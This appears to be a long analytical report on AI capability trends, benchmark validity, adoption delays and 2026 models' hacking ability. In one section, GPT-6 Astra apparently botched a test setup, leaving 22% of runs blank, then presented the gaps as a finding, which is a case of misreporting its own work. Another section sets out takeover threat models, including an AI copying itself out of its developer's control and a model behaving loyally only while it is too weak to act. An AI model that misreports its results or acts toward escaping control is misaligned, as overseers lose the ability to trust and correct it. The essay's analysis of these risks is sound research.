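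Competition limits the size of these steps. Suppose a company improves by 14 ECI points a year and holds back its newest model for nine months, leaving its customers 10.5 points behind. If a rival has released a model as good as the company's best was four months ago, the public frontier will rise by fewer than five points when the company releases its own. A company far ahead of its rivals can cause a much bigger step, and so can several companies that hold back at the same time.

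A release can also change who has an ability without changing the frontier. When a company publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run it, including people the company would have refused as customers. A price cut or a wider release has a similar effect. The company can predict these steps because it chooses the dates, but outsiders can predict very little about them from a curve of past scores.

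### Whether AI could become dangerous suddenly

Some people who worry about AI taking control from humans argue that it could become dangerous with little warning, even if progress stays gradual. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. General ability rises gradually.
2. Danger depends on whether an AI can do particular things, such as outwit the people trying to control it. As in chess, it can go from occasionally succeeding to reliably succeeding over a fairly narrow range of general ability.
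3. The dangerous abilities include copying itself out of its developer's control, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. None of these seems to require ability far beyond that of the best humans, and all of them depend on general ability, so they will probably arrive close together.
4. An AI needs a combination of these abilities to take over. When the last one arrives, an AI that was safe because it was too weak will stop being safe.

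People who make this argument often point to programming. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was somewhat useful for it in February 2025, and by November, Claude Opus 4.5 could do so much of it that many programmers changed how they worked. There was no sign of a fundamentally new method. Epoch AI's scores support this part of the argument, since the two models are eight points apart and the frontier trend would have predicted about ten over those nine months.

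The claim that the abilities will arrive close together seems the weakest. Two abilities can both depend on general ability and still need very different amounts of it. If the critical levels for the four abilities span 28 ECI points, two years will pass between the first and the last at the current rate. People could spend that time studying the earlier abilities in models that can't yet take over.

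Defenders of the argument accept that this might happen but doubt that it would help much. There may be dangerous abilities that nobody is testing for. An AI that is good at AI research could quickly make up for its other weaknesses. And if one ability arrives late, the others will have had longer to improve, so the AI will be more dangerous once it has them all.

The final change is steeper when an AI needs a combination of abilities. If it needs all four and has an independent 50% chance of having each, it has the full set only 6% of the time. At 90% each, it has the full set 66% of the time. But an AI may have more than one way to succeed. If it had four independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time. Danger would then grow more gradually, making a sudden change less likely, but this isn't very reassuring because the danger would also begin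 earlier.

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks gradual progress would give people valuable warning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MacAskill objected that the book relies on a sudden jump in capability. He thinks the crucial period is when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. During that period, people could use large amounts of AI labour to make the next generation of systems safe, and they would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

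MacAskill thinks AI could be dangerous even if its progress is smooth. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and expects that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress could happen in one year.

Mowshowitz writes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. Clara Collier, a reviewer, argued that slow, continuous progress would give people more than one chance to get things right. Mowshowitz responds that even the "slow" progress of recent years is so fast that people will effectively get only one chance, although they will first see plenty of clear warning signs, which they are ignoring so far. He agrees that a period with AI systems around the human level is a major source of hope, and that even months could make a big difference if people use them well.

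How much warning people get depends on how long the success rate takes to climb the S-curve. Under the benchmark formula from earlier, going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 / (α × rate of progress) years, where α is the slope. If the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, that is about 19 months for a slope of 5 and about five months for a slope of 20. If progress sped up three- to fivefold, as MacAskill thinks it might, the 19 months would shrink to between four and six.

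Gradual progress also gives people more warning about what an AI can do than about what it will do. Critics of MacAskill's view compare AI progress to a general who gets one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but the general's loyalty while a coup would fail is weak evidence of loyalty once a coup would succeed. Gradual growth helps people see when the army is getting large, but it helps much less with finding out what the general wants, unless they can check without relying on the general's behaviour.

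### Crashing waves or rising tides

All of this shows that steady progress can have abrupt effects, but not how often it does. The best broad evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech. The study contrasts "crashing waves", in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, with a "rising tide", in which AI gradually improves at many tasks at once.

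The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in American jobs, kept those where a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time, and turned them into short, realistic assignments. 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote responses. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the responses from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

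If progress comes in crashing waves, success should fall steeply as tasks get longer, and each improvement should move a narrow band of tasks from failure to success. Mertens and colleagues instead found a gradual decline. Making a task ten times longer reduced the log-odds of success by 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate to about 53%. When they analyzed METR's data in a similar way, the reduction was 1.08, which would lower 60% to 34%.

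Progress was still fast. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70%. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. If the trend continues, models will complete most of the tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

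The study also shows why a short doubling time needn't mean abrupt change. The length of task that models could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than on METR's tasks. But the slope is so shallow that doubling a task's length lowers the success rate only slightly, so a small improvement is enough to double the length models can complete. At that pace, success on a task in the MIT study would rise from 41% to 59% in two years. With METR's steeper slope and the same doubling time, it would rise from 19% to 81%.

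Mertens and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes a model can complete a certain number of dependent steps before it makes a fatal mistake, and that this number varies randomly from attempt to attempt. Success then falls steeply with task length if longer tasks contain many more dependent steps, and gently if they don't. A long software task may be one long chain of dependent steps, whereas a long report may consist of largely independent sections. The researchers also considered whether people had misjudged how long the tasks take, which would flatten the slope. To explain the whole difference from METR, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.

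The slope also varied between occupations. It was steepest in personal care, engineering, computing and management, and was indistinguishable from zero in about half of the occupational groups.

The study is good evidence against sudden jumps in AI's ability to do short, self-contained office work. It is weaker evidence about other work, because its design leaves out many of the tasks where abrupt change is most likely. Every assignment fit into a single prompt, and the researchers asked for responses of no more than 700 words. The models didn't have to open files, use software or recover from their own mistakes over several days. The initial filter also removed tasks that language models seemed unlikely to help with, and those are the tasks that could later go from failure to success.

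Employers could also respond abruptly to gradual gains. If a company will only hand a task over to AI once the AI succeeds 95% of the time, a rise from 94% to 95% would trigger the switch after the much larger rise from 60% to 94% had no effect. Companies with different requirements would switch at different times, though, and adoption itself takes time.

### What a trend can predict

As in the IQ example, a forecaster needs to know the critical level as well as the trend. If the frontier is now at C and the effect happens at level L, then

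years until the effect = (L − C) / slope

Suppose capability is certain to rise by 14 ECI points a year, but the critical level could be up to 10 points above or below the forecaster's best guess. The effect could then arrive up to 10/14 of a year, or about nine months, earlier or later than forecast, which is a window of almost a year and a half.

Real progress doesn't follow the trend line exactly. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for November 2026 is equivalent to about three months on one side of the line and five on the other. Measuring the trend better would therefore do little to narrow down when capability will reach the critical level. Finding out what that level is would help much more.

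People can sometimes measure the capability level at which an abrupt effect would occur. They can rate a chess grandmaster before the match, count the steps in a task and test a model on each one, or ask how cheap an attack would have to be before criminals found it worthwhile. Partial success also helps, because a model that completes a task one time in ten is probably much closer to the level than one that has never completed it. Somebody has to run enough attempts to notice, though. With 20 attempts, a model with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

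Usually, though, nobody knows what level of capability will produce the effect. If forecasters know only that the effect hasn't happened yet, then they know only that the level is above today's frontier. Even if they could predict the capability trend perfectly, they couldn't rule out that the next release will reach that level, or give a date by which some release will.

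## Why effects can lag behind test scores

A model can reach a critical level on a test and still have little effect on the world for years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that long delays are the usual case. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

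### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, that make AI more capable. Application, which they call innovation, turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and firms start using the products and change how they work. Most benefits and harms come from use, so the slowest stage limits how quickly they appear.

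Suppose a method takes two years to invent, three years to turn into a reliable product and 20 years to spread through an industry. Inventing it ten times faster would cut the total from 25 years to about 23. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit.

Their main historical example is electrification. Factories saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

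They see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults after three years, which makes AI adoption look faster. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and its buyers may have used it for many more hours.

People can start using a chatbot without rebuilding a factory, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if a product can reach everyone overnight, people will still need time to change their habits and learn its risks. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they'll need decades. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, a capable model can do some of the planning and programming needed to adopt it.

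### Tests that measure something other than the job

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but this is weak evidence that it could practise law. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, which is what language models are best at. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is a general problem. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to mark because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession much more, but filings are hard to mark because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

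Later benchmarks have come closer to real work. The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval come from 44 occupations and take professionals about seven hours on average. Brand and Burnham (2026) reported in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that by February 2026 a model had matched or beaten the professional's version on 74% of the tasks. They noted that each task includes all the necessary information and that the model can't ask the client questions.

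Models may also have become too familiar with the public tasks. The AI data company Mercor tested five models on an extended version with tasks it keeps private. The models had scored 79% to 86% on the public tasks, but scored 58% to 65% on Mercor's. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five and the highest private score. Harder tasks could explain why all five scored lower, but the change in ranking suggests that training had prepared some models for the public tasks in particular.

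Epoch AI tried a more direct approach in October 2026 by giving models its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

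In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper still counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

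The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short on every task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored almost the same on the ECI. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review written for governments, warns that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

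Epoch is one small research organisation, so other employers might get quite different results. It already partly automates one task, basic chart-making. The researchers dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

### The price of mistakes

Mistakes can delay adoption even when a test measures the right thing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already identified.

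How much reliability an employer needs depends on what a mistake costs. Take a task that an employee does in 60 minutes. Checking the AI's version takes 15 minutes, and if that version is wrong the employee starts again. With a success rate of p, the average time in minutes is

15 + 60 × (1 − p)

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, checking the AI's attempt takes 15, and the person redoes the task whenever the AI fails. At a 25% success rate, the AI saves no time on average. At 65%, the average time per task falls to 36 minutes, and at 95% it falls to 18. It can't fall below 15 while someone has to check every attempt.

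Suppose that skipping the check saves $10. If an undetected mistake costs $1,000, the employer should stop checking once the error rate falls below 1%. If it costs $100,000, perhaps because a patient sues, the error rate has to fall below 0.01%. Even if the error rate halved every four months, an employer facing the $100,000 cost would stop checking more than two years after one facing the $1,000 cost.

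Regulators also require evidence of safety before some products are released. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise.

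### Bottlenecks that move

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts take up a larger share of the time. In a 40-hour week, a worker might spend 24 hours producing reports and 16 hours on planning, meetings and checking. If AI makes the reports ten times faster to produce, the same work takes 18.4 hours, so the worker becomes about 2.2 times as productive. Another tenfold improvement saves only about two more hours. If the AI's reports also need four extra hours of checking, the first improvement makes the worker only about 1.8 times as productive.

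Brand and Burnham expect this kind of shift even if models master today's workplace benchmarks. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, delegating them and checking the results. Mollick (2026) cautions in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs, so a model that did everything on the screen would still leave much of the work undone.

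### Whether AI has to learn inside organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be applied slowly because learning through real-world practice is slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because each round on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

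Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, challenged this claim in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in April 2025. She asked Narayanan what would happen if models could learn general skills from games, code and simulations, and then apply them to messier work. After ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million.

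Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill developed mostly in a lab, such as planning weddings or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He also stressed the harm errors can do. He thought research assistants that write reports were already more useful than shopping agents, partly because a bad report does less damage than a bad purchase.

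Cotra then questioned whether reliability has to improve slowly, suggesting that models might lack only one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. With those, they could become reliable at many tasks without years of practice at each one. Narayanan accepted that a long delay wasn't logically necessary but thought it the most likely outcome. He said that a general assistant that worked out of the box by 2026 would be "a big shift".

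They disagreed most about what AI companies might do before outsiders noticed. Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up AI research, so that a far more capable system would reach the public with few precursors. Narayanan doubted this because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment. But he said evidence that companies were letting AI make broad internal decisions would substantially change his mind.

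*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This makes Cotra's scenario look less imminent, although the test covers only one research problem. Progress on freelance work is much more favourable to her scenario.

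### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects for which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

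Of the scores below, those up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the later ones come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
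| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from better testing. The first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By the time of Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. Results also improved because a second AI agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. This improvement fits Cotra's suggestion that error-checking is one of the missing abilities, although here the researchers had to add it.

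Better testing can't explain all of the gains, because Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, though it also had a larger budget because it costs more to run. The index also avoids the bar exam's problem, since the tasks were real commissions and people judged the results. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. One of GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom pictures had come from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

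The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year weakens the claim that AI must learn most practical skills slowly, one organisation at a time. It doesn't refute the claim, because outsiders don't know what the companies trained their models on, and it may have included a lot of similar work. But if companies can gather enough examples to produce that rise in a year, the need for examples doesn't slow progress much on this sort of project.

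The index is much weaker evidence about adoption. A freelance project already has a written brief and a file to hand over, so a client can replace the freelancer with AI without reorganising anything. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what slows adoption, freelancers should feel the effects well before hospital staff do. A fall in freelance work would therefore fit their account, but rapid automation of jobs inside large, regulated organisations would contradict it.

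Some usage data does point to faster adoption. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. Near-daily use is more informative than the number of people who have ever tried a chatbot, but it doesn't show how much of their work frequent users have handed over to AI.

### Why misuse can move faster

Most of these delays arise because an institution has to decide that AI is safe, legal and worth reorganising for, but a criminal doesn't need an institution's approval. Cotra made this point to Narayanan, arguing that AI may take decades to reach the most cautious employer, but one user is enough to cause a disaster. Cotra also argued that regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain harmful uses the way they restrain helpful ones.

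Mistakes also matter less to an attacker than to an employer. No employer would keep an accountant who got only 2% of the accounts right, but someone attacking 200 similar computer systems, with an independent 2% chance of breaking into each, has about a 98% chance of getting into at least one. The attacker needn't care if the failed attempts damage other people's systems.

Hacking also lacks the features that slowed the development of self-driving cars. An attacker can copy much of the software that a target uses and practise on the copy as often as necessary, without hurting anyone or alerting the target. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, much of hacking is therefore more like chess than driving. However, private networks are harder to copy because they have unusual settings and unknown defences.

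Other brakes remain. For a criminal, the earlier rule that an attempt pays when p × V > c becomes

p × V > c + q × S

where q is the chance of arrest on each attempt and S is what the criminal would lose by it. Take the earlier $100 attempt that works one time in ten. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an arrest that the criminal would pay $500,000 to avoid raises the threshold for a worthwhile target from $1,000 to $6,000. If computing then becomes 13 times cheaper, the threshold falls only to about $5,100. For someone in a country that won't prosecute, it falls to $77. Cheaper AI should therefore tempt people who are already beyond the reach of the police much more than it tempts everyone else.

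Money is becoming less of a barrier to crime, at least where computing is the main expense. AI can also supply some of the technical knowledge a thief needs, but the thief still has to choose victims, collect the money and hide where it came from. Speeding up the technical work doesn't remove these bottlenecks, so existing criminal groups that can already do the other steps are likely to benefit first.

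Companies can also refuse to serve suspected criminals, but this delays them only temporarily. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from someone who has already downloaded it.

For biological weapons, physical materials may be a greater constraint than knowledge. In the exchange with Cotra, Narayanan favoured controlling those materials, for instance by screening orders and checking customers' identities. He also thought the world was badly prepared for pandemics, regardless of AI.

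Defenders can lower both the chance that an attack works and what the attacker earns from it. But most defenders are lawful organisations, so they face the delays that slow the adoption of new technology. A hospital has to test a security update before installing it on machines that keep patients alive, and an attacker can exploit the flaw it fixes in the meantime. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it can also leave a hospital exposed for longer.

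In April 2025, Narayanan thought cybersecurity was in a fairly good position. He said attackers may need only one way in, but defenders can automate their own searches and use several layers of protection. He wanted researchers to measure the balance by pitting automated attackers against automated defenders, as the US defence research agency DARPA did in a competition that ended in 2016. If attackers gained more than defenders as models improved, he would take that as evidence that some level of capability might call for slowing down. He saw no such evidence at the time, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

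## Whether the 2026 models broke the trend

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026 seemed to show a jump in hacking ability within two months. Researchers still disagree about how large the jump was, partly because they tested different skills and, sometimes without realising it, different versions of the model.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A newly found vulnerability often lets an attacker do no more than crash the program. An exploit goes further, for example by running the attacker's own code. This usually takes several steps, because modern software has layers of protection that limit what an attacker gains from any one flaw. Exploit development is therefore a chained task, in which a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate.

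In March 2026, Anthropic's security researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway another 29 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

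The researchers also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale, where level 5 means full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100, and level 3 in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. Minor crashes more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the gains to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

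The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. In June, Epoch AI noted that no unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws in source code. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Even the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was found over about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total.

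The case sceptics cite most often is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools that had already searched the code. But those tools had presumably removed most of the flaws that any AI could find, so an improvement would be hard to demonstrate on curl.

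AISLE, a startup that sells an AI tool for finding flaws, reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, its researchers gave the models the relevant piece of code, and for the OpenBSD flaw they also hinted at what to look for. Even then, only one of eight models fully identified that flaw. When the security company Semgrep pointed models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to the right files without such hints, none found the flaw.

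Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. Skill at writing exploits helps with both, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### AISI's time horizons

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with 80% time horizons like METR's. In each task, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

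In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for models since late 2024, which is 5.9-fold growth in a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

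The February estimate doesn't depend much on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks gave a similar figure, 4.2 months. But AISI had nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time between November and February, so a model exactly on the February trend could still have looked like a break from the November one.

It is hard to say how far above the trend the two models were, because the tasks were too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

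AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In its larger simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and even more would probably help. The 2.5 million limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what they can do, both because of the limit and because the models act through simple software. The task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks.

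### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small company's network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, found that it was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

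The number of steps completed rose more gradually than the number of full completions, which went from none to three. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, in three of ten. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate from 30% to 60% would require cutting the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%.

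GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in two of ten attempts by AISI's first count and three of ten by a later one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI had concluded the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models. Ten attempts is too few to rank the models with confidence. If two equally good models completed the range nine times between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would still happen more than a third of the time.

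Neither range had anyone defending it. The models started with access to the network, and nothing happened if they set off an alarm.

### Seven months ahead or on schedule

Two attempts to combine the hacking tests came out about a month apart, and their estimates for Mythos Preview look incompatible.

| | *How good is Mythos?*, May 2026 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, months ahead of trend | 0.75 (90th percentile: 2.6) | 7 (90% interval: 3 to 13) |
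| GPT-5.5, months ahead of trend | 1.36 (90th percentile: 4.8) | 3 (90% interval: 1 to 5) |
| Tests used | AISI's tests, CyberGym and a Microsoft test | About 15 benchmarks |

*How good is Mythos?* and Epoch AI give roughly similar estimates for GPT-5.5. For Mythos Preview, even the high estimate in *How good is Mythos?* is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, so ordinary uncertainty is unlikely to explain the difference.

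Much of the explanation is that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint (a copy saved during development) and the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. AISI's first report and Microsoft's test both used the early checkpoint, and *How good is Mythos?* relied on both. Epoch AI agrees that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The post may therefore have been about right for the early checkpoint, which most of its data came from, but Anthropic's partners were using the stronger version.

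Saturated tests also hid some of the difference. The post's strongest evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger 1,507 known flaws from their descriptions. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But Epoch AI thinks the benchmark is essentially saturated, so the close scores are weak evidence that the two models are equally good. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the best models can crash at least 95% of the programs if any flaw counts.

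CyberGym also tests only whether a model can make a program crash, and Microsoft's test measures a defensive skill, writing rules that detect attacks. Neither measures exploit development, where Anthropic's evidence of a leap is strongest.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes results on two harder exploit tests released in May. ExploitBench uses 41 past flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past V8's main internal barrier. It ran its own code in V8 on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model did this, on two flaws, with the help of proprietary software. On ExploitGym, which has 898 past flaws and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 15 times.

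Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself. But academic researchers led the work on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators verified the results.

The new tests could make the jump look bigger than it was. Much of Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Lewis's worry about general benchmarks also applies here, because new tests that sharply separate the strongest models can bend the trend. Epoch AI's trend also begins only in early 2025, which leaves little history for comparison.

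GPT-5.5 is four to five times cheaper per token, so someone with a fixed budget might get more from it on tasks that both models can do.

Epoch AI's conclusion is still better supported for exploit development, because its analysis used the version that partners received and included tests that the best models hadn't saturated. But the interval is wide, and the lead could have been as small as three months. Neither analysis settles how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws.

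### The Firefox result

The sceptics' most striking number comes from Anthropic's account of its Firefox test. Anthropic gave the models 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an older version of the browser, and each model made five attempts starting from each group. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution, meaning it could run its own code, in 72.4% of its 250 attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

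Almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

The 181 successes therefore involved far fewer than 181 different exploits. Anthropic had also turned off some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, and at least one sceptic wondered whether Mythos Preview had learned about them in training.

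Some of these objections have good replies. Opus 4.6 had access to the same two flaws but almost never used them successfully. Choosing the most promising flaw was part of the task, and a real attacker would do the same. Even without the two flaws, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

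Still, the headline figure depends heavily on which flaws the target contains. Mythos Preview usually succeeded when two especially useful flaws were present, but succeeded about once in 23 attempts without them.

The later benchmarks better show how widely the skill applies. On ExploitBench, with standard protections turned on, Mythos Preview succeeded on about half of 41 separate flaws. On ExploitGym, with standard protections turned off, it had 157 successes, which is 17% of the total, or about 27% of the flaws that Epoch AI thinks anyone could exploit in this way. Both scores are well below 72%, but they show that the model's skill wasn't limited to two lucky finds.

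### The jump in general ability

Mythos Preview also seemed to break the trend in general ability. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, using mostly internal benchmarks, and fits a line with one bend to the scores of its best models. The slope after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend.

Placing the bend at Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, gives the highest ratio. Growth then rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3 times the usual pace. Two months at that pace would equal about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart gives a smaller jump of about eight points in two months, which would normally have taken about half a year.

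The steeper slope depends almost entirely on one new model. If the bend is placed at Opus 4.5 instead, the slope ratio is 1.86. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI.

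The technology writer Ramez Naam objected that Claude was only catching up with its rivals. He used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale. The jump looked much less impressive on that scale, although at least one of his converted scores doesn't seem to match the public index.

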